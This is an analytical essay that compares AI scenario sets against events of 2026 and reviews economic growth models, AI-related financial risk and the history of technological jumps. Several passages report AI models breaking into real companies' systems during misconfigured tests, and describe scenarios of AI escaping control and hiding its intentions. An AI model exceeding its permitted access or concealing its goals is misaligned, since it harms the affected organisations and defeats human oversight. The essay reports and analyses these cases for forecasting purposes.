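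The earlier British set had a scenario closer to the 2026 cases in which models broke into real systems. It was called Unpredictable Advanced AI and had the lowest possible score for safety. In the 2026 revision, the planners merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped, and replaced it with the more hopeful Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities. But the merger made accidents with advanced AI part of a much more extreme world, in which AI surpasses human experts and hides its intentions. The models in the 2026 break-ins were far from that, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

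In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team realises early in 2027 that its AI could probably escape and survive on its own if it wanted to. The risk that AI acts against its makers is central to the story, but it comes mainly from AI having its own goals. In 2026, a badly configured test was enough to create that risk.

On 12 June 2026, the same month the British set appeared, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The British planners did imagine the United States limiting access to its AI. In the Take-Off scenario, close allies get the best models several months after the American government, and the public gets them later still. But this happens in 2029 or later, and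 the planners mention export controls mainly in connection with chips.

In an annex, the planners list conditions that must hold for the scenarios with the most adoption and the most job losses. One is that Britain keeps its access to the leading models. This is an uncomfortable assumption for Transformation Economy, where British businesses depend on two American companies. A civil servant could usefully have asked what happens if a foreign government's decision leaves a hospital or tax office without its AI model for three weeks, but she would have had to read the annex closely and think of that question herself.

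In AI 2027, a government also takes growing control of the leading company, OpenBrain, which keeps one of its best models from the public. Neither event is a recall of a model that customers already use. The OECD paper mentions that a divided world could limit access to computing power, data and skilled people, but has no scenario about this.

### A pause and a fall in shares

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. No other laboratory did the same. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so a scenario set loses little by leaving out a pause of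 this size.

The scenarios still largely assume that no leading company will hold back voluntarily. In the British set, competition drives every developer forward, and safety improves through research, international standards or lessons from accidents. Hobbs and colleagues allow for public caution or government policy to slow AI down, but not for a leading company to choose to wait. AI 2027 comes closest, since its story depends on a decision to slow down. But the company makes that decision with government officials, in response to strong evidence that its AI has turned against it.

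The British scenarios cover a fall in AI shares most fully. In both of the slower ones, a market correction hits AI companies in 2028. In Slow Burn, it reduces credit, cash and business investment across the British economy, and many start-ups collapse. Large technology companies survive, there is no recession, and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. In AI 2027, by contrast, the stock market rises by 30% in 2026, led by AI companies. The OECD paper mentions a sharp drop in AI investment as one possible cause of a stall.

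The real fall came two years earlier than in the British scenarios. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, lost 5.5% on 5 November 2026 and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

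In both British scenarios the correction accompanies a slowdown in AI progress. In Open Frontier, for example, businesses switch to cheap open models, and the value of the leading developers falls. In autumn 2026, by contrast, shares fell while AI was improving faster than before, and investors were worried about borrowing, returns on spending and political limits on data centres. None of the five British scenarios combines rapid AI progress with falling AI shares, but a technology can succeed while many of the companies that borrowed to build it fail, as British railway investors found in the 1840s.

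The planners acknowledged talk of a bubble but concluded that a downturn was "unlikely to mirror the scale or severity of the crash in 2008", because companies had often paid for their data centres from their own profits. This reason has weakened since June. The Bank of England reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). A banking crisis will not necessarily follow, but the British scenarios leave out the possibility. They include a crash whose losses stop at start-ups and investment, and none in which the losses spread further.

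Users can also remove a break that the planners included. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British set to test its own plans. It chose only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because all three assume advanced AI, which meant dropping both scenarios with a market correction. The choice made sense for a department that wanted to know how powerful AI would affect hospitals. But a health service also depends on tax revenue and on suppliers that may be heavily in debt, and the two dropped scenarios would have led the department to ask how a correction would affect both.

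The British planners can answer most of these criticisms by saying that their scenarios are not mutually exclusive. They expect the real future to combine elements of several, and they encourage departments to write their own versions and test plans against unexpected shocks. Their guide gives three examples of shocks: safety checks that fail because nobody can evaluate general intelligence, big technology companies that fall behind, and surprising global agreement on safety standards. The first resembles what went wrong in the cybersecurity tests. But the planners reject incoherent combinations and then say that the future will mix the remaining scenarios, which leaves users to combine them, the hardest part of the work. One scenario that combined fast progress, unreliable AI and a fall in share prices would have been more useful.

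### Marking AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 is the only one of the four with enough dated claims to be scored. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the story. At that speed, the superhuman programmer would arrive after about 35 months instead of 23, around March 2028 rather than March 2027.

Critics focused on how much AI helps researchers, which drives everything else in the scenario. The AI Futures Project conceded that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, because it had not yet seen METR's trial of experienced programmers. AI tools slowed the programmers in the trial by about 20%, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The project's revised estimate was that AI helped researchers about as much in late 2025 as it had originally estimated for early 2025. In a discussion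 at Second Thoughts, a blog that had criticised the scenario's record, one of the forecasters argued that this part of the scenario scored very low mostly because the starting estimate had been corrected, not because growth had been slower. He also said that leading AI companies' revenue was ahead of the prediction.

Events were lagging behind AI 2027 in February, but by November 2026 the scenario looked more accurate, and anyone who had dismissed it had reason to reconsider. In the scenario, AI has doubled the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms by about the start of 2027. Lifland and his colleagues inferred a similar factor of 1.7 for Anthropic in November 2026, though the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. Kokotajlo's group also now gives 2027 as the date for a superhuman AI researcher, the same year as in the original story.

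The detail in AI 2027 makes it easy to check against events, but also easy to believe too much. Its prediction about share prices, for example, was wrong at the first test. The AI Futures Project defends detail because concrete predictions can turn out to be false, and comparing them with events gives another way to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. The experience of 2026 supports that defence, since within a year readers could see which parts of the story were early, late or wrong, whereas the British and Forum planners placed most of their claims in 2028 or later.

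### The sets and the events of 2026

| | OECD | British government, 2026 | World Economic Forum | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | Four speeds of AI progress, with eight variants | Five scenarios from six uncertainties | Four, from AI progress and workers' readiness | One story with two endings |
| Held fixed | One growth rule per scenario | Better AI, wider use, no new British policy | Everything outside the two axes | AI speeds up its own research; a race with China |
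| Most extreme case | Superintelligence | AI with hidden goals controls critical systems | AI displaces workers who can't retrain | AI kills almost everyone |
| Consequences of the break | Not followed | Followed up to the worst harm | Followed for jobs | Followed to the end |
| AI solves famous open problems | Mentioned as a general ability, for 2030 | Mentioned as a general ability, for 2030 | Outside the axes | Implied by AI that outdoes human researchers |
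| Models break into real systems | Absent | Central to one scenario, but not during tests | Outside the axes | Escape is a central fear, but not by accident |
| Government forces a model's withdrawal | Absent | Restricted access mentioned, from 2029 | Outside the axes | Government control is central, but no recall |
| Laboratory delays training | Absent | Absent | Outside the axes | Central, but after evidence of danger |
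| AI shares fall sharply | Falling investment mentioned as a cause of a stall | In two scenarios, in 2028, with slower AI progress | Outside the axes | Shares rise |

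## Do economic forecasts of AI allow for a break?

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth range from almost no change to growth many times faster than today's. They disagree partly because they expect different things of the technology and partly because they use different kinds of models. Some models contain a feedback that lets growth speed up, while others can only add a fixed amount to the old trend, whatever numbers the economist enters.

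### Tasks times savings

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years. In early experiments AI had cut labour costs by about 27%, and labour made up about 57% of the cost of such tasks. The gain is therefore

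0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7% over ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year. With extra investment the economy grows a little more, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate as a 1.1–1.6% increase in output over the decade.

If AI affects twice as many tasks, the gain doubles to 1.4%. If it also saves twice as much on each, the gain is 2.8%, which is still less than 0.3 points a year. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses much larger inputs. It assumes that companies use AI for all 19.9% of the tasks and that AI raises productivity on them by 175.1%, a figure extrapolated from experiments in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. The result is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20% over ten years. This is 28 times Acemoglu's estimate because the inputs, multiplied together, are 28 times as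 large as his.

A 20% gain would add about 1.8 points a year to growth, a large change. But nothing in the formula makes this year's gain increase next year's, so growth falls back to its old rate once AI has spread to all the tasks. The formula produces a break only if an analyst enters a large enough number.

Acemoglu's inputs came from the tools of 2023 and are now out of date. He had a reason to keep them low, since most of the evidence on savings, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out, came from tasks that are fairly easy for AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online reply, faults him for dismissing AI's effect on scientific research in a single sentence when that effect alone could double productivity growth. Better inputs would not answer this objection, because his formula has no place for research.

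The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) takes its two factors from Acemoglu and applies the same approach to a much longer period. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that it projects a gain in output of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. They also cite an OECD estimate that, in the countries where AI affects the most work, it could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker over ten years.

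### When growth can speed up

In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth*, the economist Chad Jones explains why research matters so much. Giving a million workers a computer takes a million computers, but one new idea can make any number of workers more productive. In the long run, living standards therefore depend on the total number of ideas, and so far ideas have come from people.

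A common way to write this is

*g* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *A* is its current level and *R* is the amount of research. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If only people do research, *R* grows roughly with the number of researchers, and growth stays steady or slows. Now suppose AI does the research, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to *A*, because better technology makes them cheaper to run. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

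*g* = *A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, growth slows down because the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the number of AI researchers.

If an economy starts with 2% growth and λ is 1, a β of 0.5 gives growth of 2.2% after ten years, 4% after fifty and 20% after ninety. Soon afterwards the equation gives an infinite value, so something it omits must take over. If β is 1.5, growth falls to 1.8% after ten years and 1.3% after fifty. The gap between the two economies after ten years is only 0.4 percentage points, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide. An economy could therefore accelerate for a long time before forecasters could tell from the growth figures.

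Estimates of β are based on past data. Wynne and Derr's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, cites a 2020 finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that researchers had become less productive in many fields. With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3 for the American economy and 0.2 for computer chips. On those figures, the feedback would work in chips but not in the economy as a whole.

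The condition is easier to meet if AI also does ordinary work, since companies can then reinvest the extra output in more machines, which produce more output and do more research. Karger and colleagues describe Trammell and Korinek's review of models with both feedbacks, in which growth can depart from the near-steady path of the past two centuries. They also report that Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of such "explosive growth" by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

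The main argument against explosive growth concerns bottlenecks. If a research project takes ten months and AI instantly does nine months' worth of the work, the last month remains, so research runs at most ten times as fast. In general, if AI instantly does a share *s* of the work, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *s*). Jones has made this argument about research, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas*. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That estimate is compatible with the argument, because AI would need to do only about 41% of the work to have that effect.

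However, the automated share can rise, and going from 90% to 99% of the work raises the limit from 10 times to 100 times. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also cites a 2026 model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI takes over the remaining steps, some of which, such as clinical trials, may take time however clever the researcher is.

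In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled how wages would change on the way to AGI, meaning AI that can do every task people can. They ranked human tasks by complexity and assumed that technology automates increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough harder tasks left, people keep finding work and wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, AI eventually does them all and wages collapse. Wages may fall even earlier if companies automate faster than they invest in new capital. Whether the model contains a break therefore depends on one assumption about tasks that nobody has automated yet. Karger and colleagues describe another model, of an economy after AGI, in which Korinek found that productivity growth could exceed 18% a year while wages collapsed unless governments redistributed income.

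### Official forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the economic projections behind the American budget. CBO (2026) projected in January that growth would be 2.2% in 2026 and 1.8% in each of the next two years, with unemployment between 4.4% and 4.6%. In February, CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) extended the 1.8% average to 2036. CBO expects AI to raise productivity, but the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that CBO assumes a boost of only 0.1 percentage points a year, which would make the economy about 1% larger after ten years. Trump administration officials expected growth of 3–4% in 2026, according to Lawder and Cowan of Reuters.

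CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI transforms the economy and growth is 10%, and that growth is otherwise 1.8%. The average forecast is then 3.4%, but the middle outcome is 1.8% and stays there until the chance passes 50%. So CBO's central figure doesn't show whether its economists consider a break impossible or merely less likely than not.

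In a 2025 article for the Dallas Fed, Wynne and Derr charted American output per person since 1870 and extended the chart to 2050 along several lines. In one, AI ends scarcity and output shoots upwards. In another, AI wipes out humanity and output falls to zero. They called both lines hypothetical and thought there was little evidence for either. In the case they considered more reasonable, AI adds 0.3 points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which leaves each American a few thousand dollars a year better off by 2050. That was the lowest figure in the range economists at Goldman Sachs had estimated, which ran from 0.3 to 3 points with a median of 1.5.

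The blogger Sean Richey complained in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the extreme lines had no model behind them. He was right, and the lack of a model makes them less useful for planning. The chart includes a break but no chain of causes leading to it, and it leaves a wide gap between 0.3 points and infinity, where most of the disagreement among economists lies.

### What economists expect if AI advances fast

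Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth in three possible worlds, which separates their views about AI from their views about the economy. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). In the "slow" world of 2030, AI is a capable assistant. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the "rapid" one, it does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today.

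In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year when not told which AI scenario to assume. The usual official and private forecasts are about 2%. Economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, including 14% to rapid progress. If AI does advance rapidly, so that machines can do most human work, they expected growth of 3.5%, only about half a point above the American average of about 3% since 1947.

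The figure for rapid progress was around 4% across all the expert groups, so the AI specialists and superforecasters as a whole were somewhat more optimistic than the economists. But there was more disagreement within the groups than between them. The forecasters also disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle the argument about growth.

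The gap between 3.5% growth and the rates in the most extreme models is much larger than the gap between 2.5% and 3.5%. Over 25 years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year becomes 1.9 times as large, and one growing at 3.5% becomes 2.4 times as large. At 18%, it would become 63 times as large.

| Forecast | Growth or gain from AI | Feedback that can speed growth up |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points a year for ten years | No |
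| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | Output 3.7% higher by 2075 | No |
| CBO, 2026 | 0.1 points | No |
| Wynne and Derr, preferred case, 2025 | 0.3 points a year for ten years | No |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, if AI advances rapidly | Growth of 3.5% a year | Depends on the respondent |
| Korinek's economy after AGI | Productivity growth above 18% a year | Yes |

Economists said they were cautious because companies adopt technology slowly, the population is ageing, infrastructure may run short, and earlier technologies changed growth only gradually. Federal Reserve economists made a similar case in a paper that Gizmodo summarised, noting that large firms use AI far more than small ones and that advances in computing accumulated for decades before productivity took off.

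This argument is strong for the next few years. Even at OpenAI, agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026. The argument is weaker for the rapid world, where AI is already as cheap and reliable as people and could help install itself. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of the year's acceleration, so the economists might now give the rapid world a probability above 14%.

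### Borrowing for AI

Slow adoption would disappoint the investors paying for the data centres. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies' bond issues would more than double that year, to about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The industry, including chip makers and data-centre operators, was borrowing more than the British government, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

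The Bank of England put the cloud companies' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion. This is not an estimate of losses. Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the total includes leases, orders and guarantees for data centres. Some of these commitments are held by separate companies set up for the purpose, so investors can't easily see how much a cloud company might have to pay.

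Some of the money also moves in a circle. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid anything. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such arrangements make real demand hard to judge.

The Bank described how trouble might spread if investors came to expect less revenue from AI. The cloud companies could struggle to meet their commitments, and their lenders would lose money. Investors who had borrowed to buy shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their own loans. During the autumn's fall in AI shares, some hedge funds did reduce their borrowing, which made the fall worse, but other markets were little affected.

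Separate companies with hidden guarantees also played a part in 2007. Many of those companies relied on short-term commercial paper, whereas bondholders usually have to wait years for repayment, so a run on AI debt would probably be slower, except where investors have themselves borrowed for short periods. The ECB judged that banks had little direct exposure to AI assets and could absorb shocks well, but that losses could reach them through funds and other lenders. In December 2025, the Bank of England was already warning about AI shares when it announced plans to let high-street banks hold less capital, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

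### A crisis in which AI succeeds

The Bank was mainly worried that AI would disappoint. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, described a crisis in which AI works too well. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which it published with Alap Shah on 22 February 2026, is written as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, American shares have fallen 38% by then and unemployment is 10.2%, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune.

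In the memo, AI agents replace large numbers of office workers, who cut their spending and take worse-paid jobs, which pushes down other people's wages. This then hurts lenders, as Fortune (2026) described. In the $13 trillion mortgage market, people with excellent credit records can no longer afford their payments. Software companies also default on private loans because their customers now use AI to write their own programs.

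Share prices fell the next day. In the newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas blamed the memo for an 821-point drop in the Dow Jones index and falls of nearly 13% in IBM and 9% in the investment firm KKR. That is probably too simple. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed only part of the dip to the memo. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news.

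Citadel Securities, a trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Other economists objected that productivity booms have historically raised growth (Cingari, 2026, *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*). The accounting partly supports them, because whatever a machine produces is still somebody's income, but how much of that income is spent depends on who receives it. Suppose a company replaces a worker who earned $100,000 and spent $90,000, and the company's owners spend only $40,000 of the money saved. Total spending falls by $50,000 unless prices fall, companies invest more or the government steps in. Central banks could also cut interest rates, although in 2008 they soon ran out of room to do so.

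Citrini's memo is a scenario rather than a forecast, and it has so many steps that it is less likely than it sounds. The direct losses may not be very large. If 5% of mortgages by value defaulted and lenders lost 40% on each, the loss would be $260 billion, less than 1% of a year's American output. Whether that became a crisis would depend on who held the loans and how those holders had borrowed. But the memo does include a feedback loop that the British government's AI scenarios leave out, in which job losses hurt lenders and lenders' losses lead to more job losses.

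### The link that was missing in 2007

Several models that economists now apply to AI leave out banks, as the Federal Reserve's 2007 simulations did. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* models what happens when people learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. In the model, spending and inflation rise immediately. It includes households, firms, a government and a central bank, but no banks or other lenders, so it can't show what happens if people borrow against the expected gains and those gains don't come. Acemoglu's formula and the research equation have no lenders either.

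Central banks now describe in words the link from loan losses to borrowing costs that the Federal Reserve left out of its modelling in 2007. In its December 2025 report, as The Edge Singapore summarised it, the Bank of England expected about half of the $5 trillion to be spent on AI over five years to come from outside the companies spending it, mostly as debt. It warned that a fall in share prices would make households spend less, which the Federal Reserve had modelled, and that losses on loans to AI companies would raise borrowing costs for other businesses.

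The Bank is also testing the link. It is asking banks, investors and asset managers how they would react to a severe global downturn, and tracing how their reactions would affect the supply of credit. In this scenario, the value of AI companies falls and the development of AI is held back, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The Bank's separate 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption will also include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), but that test concerns cyber attacks, not credit.

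That exercise covers the channel the Federal Reserve missed, but only for a world where AI falls short. If AI instead advanced rapidly and office workers stopped paying their mortgages, the Bank would need a different scenario. Officials had discussed basing the next exercise on AI turmoil but had not made a decision by October.

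## How often do predicted breaks fail to happen?

People who expect a break that never comes spend money on preparations or give up gains, and they may ignore the next warning.

Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel prize in economics, forecast in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He had some evidence for this, since a program he built with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw in the 1950s had proved dozens of theorems from a famous treatise on logic, and he expected other mental work to follow. By 1985 machines could do only a small part of human work, and the best models of 2026 still fall short of a good employee on many ordinary tasks. Simon and Newell had also forecast in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's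 Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost thirty years later than they had forecast.

Ravi Batra, an economist at Southern Methodist University, predicted a depression in his 1987 bestseller, *The Great Depression of 1990*. He argued that depressions follow a cycle several decades long, and that wealth had become concentrated in few hands, as it had in the 1920s, which encourages banks to make risky loans. A recession did begin in July 1990, but output fell by only about 1.4%, and the economy then grew for ten years. The Dow Jones index roughly quadrupled during the 1990s, so anyone who sold American shares at the end of 1989 to wait for the depression missed that rise.

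In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. He has since withdrawn the forecast. He was more wrong about the work than about the technology, since radiologists adopted AI eagerly and demand for scans grew.

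Other predicted breaks get less attention when they fail to happen. Hyperloop, for example, was a plan to send passengers through near-vacuum tubes. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who reviews his own predictions every January, notes that every company formed to sell it has shut down.

People remember these cases because they are striking, so we can't use them, or Bezemer's list of successful forecasters, to estimate how often such forecasts fail. It is better to start by asking how often technology jumps at all.

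### Counting jumps in technology

AI Impacts, the project behind the 2016 survey of AI researchers, tried to answer this question in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020). Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, was one of the four main researchers. They gathered about 90 suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). They then studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the cost of books.

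The researchers measured each jump in years of progress. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later it reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

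They found 88 jumps, in 20 of the 38 trends. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Approximate size in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
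| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
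| High-temperature superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, or roughly a 2% chance in any twenty years. Yet these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress, averaged across the trends. Several famous inventions caused little or no jump. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of earlier image-recognition systems. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

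These figures have serious limits. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share with a jump is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. Much of the data is patchy, and one researcher judged which jumps were robust. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to project past progress. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships were expected to grow at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that allows for the accelerating growth of warships.

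A jump may also change very little. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The printing press, by contrast, produced no clear jump in the number of books, but after its invention the time it took for book production to double fell from 104 years to 43, a regime shift that a count of jumps would miss. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking, but it fits AI since 2024, when reasoning models started higher than older models and then improved faster.

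The ten-year yardstick is also very demanding for a fast technology. At one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, so METR's time horizon would have to rise about 145,000-fold at once. Models would have to go from managing a two-hour task to managing more than a century of work in one step. AI could transform the economy without ever passing this test, so the rarity of jumps in past technology gives only weak reassurance.

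### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. They present this as the median outcome.

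"AI as Normal Technology" separates AI progress into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest. When electricity reached factories, owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. It took about 40 years to learn to put power wherever the work was, rearrange the building and retrain the workers, and a better motor would not have shortened that much.

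Narayanan added evidence on reliability in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful for those tasks if it does the same 70% every time, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check all its work. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

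Some critics accept part of this argument. *ai is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that a gradual start does not make AI like past technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) says the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it does, the analogy with electricity fails, because electric motors did not help redesign factories. The post suggests AI could get there if people were paid to record themselves doing a task and the next model were trained on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many bottlenecks are outside the AI. For example, clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, and a better model would not do the work of enrolling patients.

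They are less certain about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own better successors. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter that the field was nowhere close to it, and conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 Narayanan thought companies could achieve it in the laboratory. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He still doubted that it would put people out of work, because AI improves most on tasks that a computer can check.

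Other people close to the industry disagree about how much this exception matters. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he now expected AI to automate AI research end to end, making the future nearly impossible to forecast. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden takeoff.

In May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cited the journalist Derek Thompson, a critic of their views on safety, who agreed that growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, described AI adoption as so normal that it was boring. These observations fit the theory that AI is a normal technology well, but they would also fit the early years of a faster change, since the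 two theories disagree mostly about what comes later.

The year's evidence on what AI can do went against Narayanan and Kapoor. In his July talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great human scientific inventions, apart from a few narrow cases. By the end of November, AI had solved or advanced hundreds of open mathematical problems. Computers can check proofs, so his distinction between checkable and uncheckable work still holds, but the exceptions are no longer few. METR's November report on Anthropic's speed-up is also evidence against their view.

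The 2026 break-ins are a problem for a different part of the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves society time to respond. But Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a correct setup would have prevented this, and that they recommend exactly this kind of ordinary security. Even so, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms did not protect the victims.

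### When most alarms are false

Even a good warning signal will mostly give false alarms if breaks are rare. Suppose breaks come in 5% of periods, and a signal catches 80% of them but also fires in 20% of calm periods. In 1,000 periods there are 50 breaks, and the signal fires for 40 of them. It also fires in 190 of the 950 calm periods. The chance that a firing signal means a break is therefore

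(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

About five in six alarms are false, but preparing for an alarm is still worthwhile if it costs less than 17% of the loss it would prevent in a real break. The table assumes that a break costs 100, and that preparing costs 10 each time and prevents the whole loss.

| Policy over 1,000 periods | Spent on preparing | Lost in breaks | Total |
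|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Always prepare | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Prepare when the signal fires | 2,300 | 1,000 | 3,300 |

If preparing cost 20 instead of 10, following the signal would cost 5,600 in total, more than doing nothing. The absence of a signal is also useful because it lowers the estimated chance of a break from 5% to about 1.3%, making it safer to relax.

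Halving the false alarms would raise the share of warnings followed by a break from 17% to about 30%, whereas catching every break would raise it only to 21%. When breaks are rare, a forecaster therefore becomes more useful by warning less often in calm times than by catching every break.

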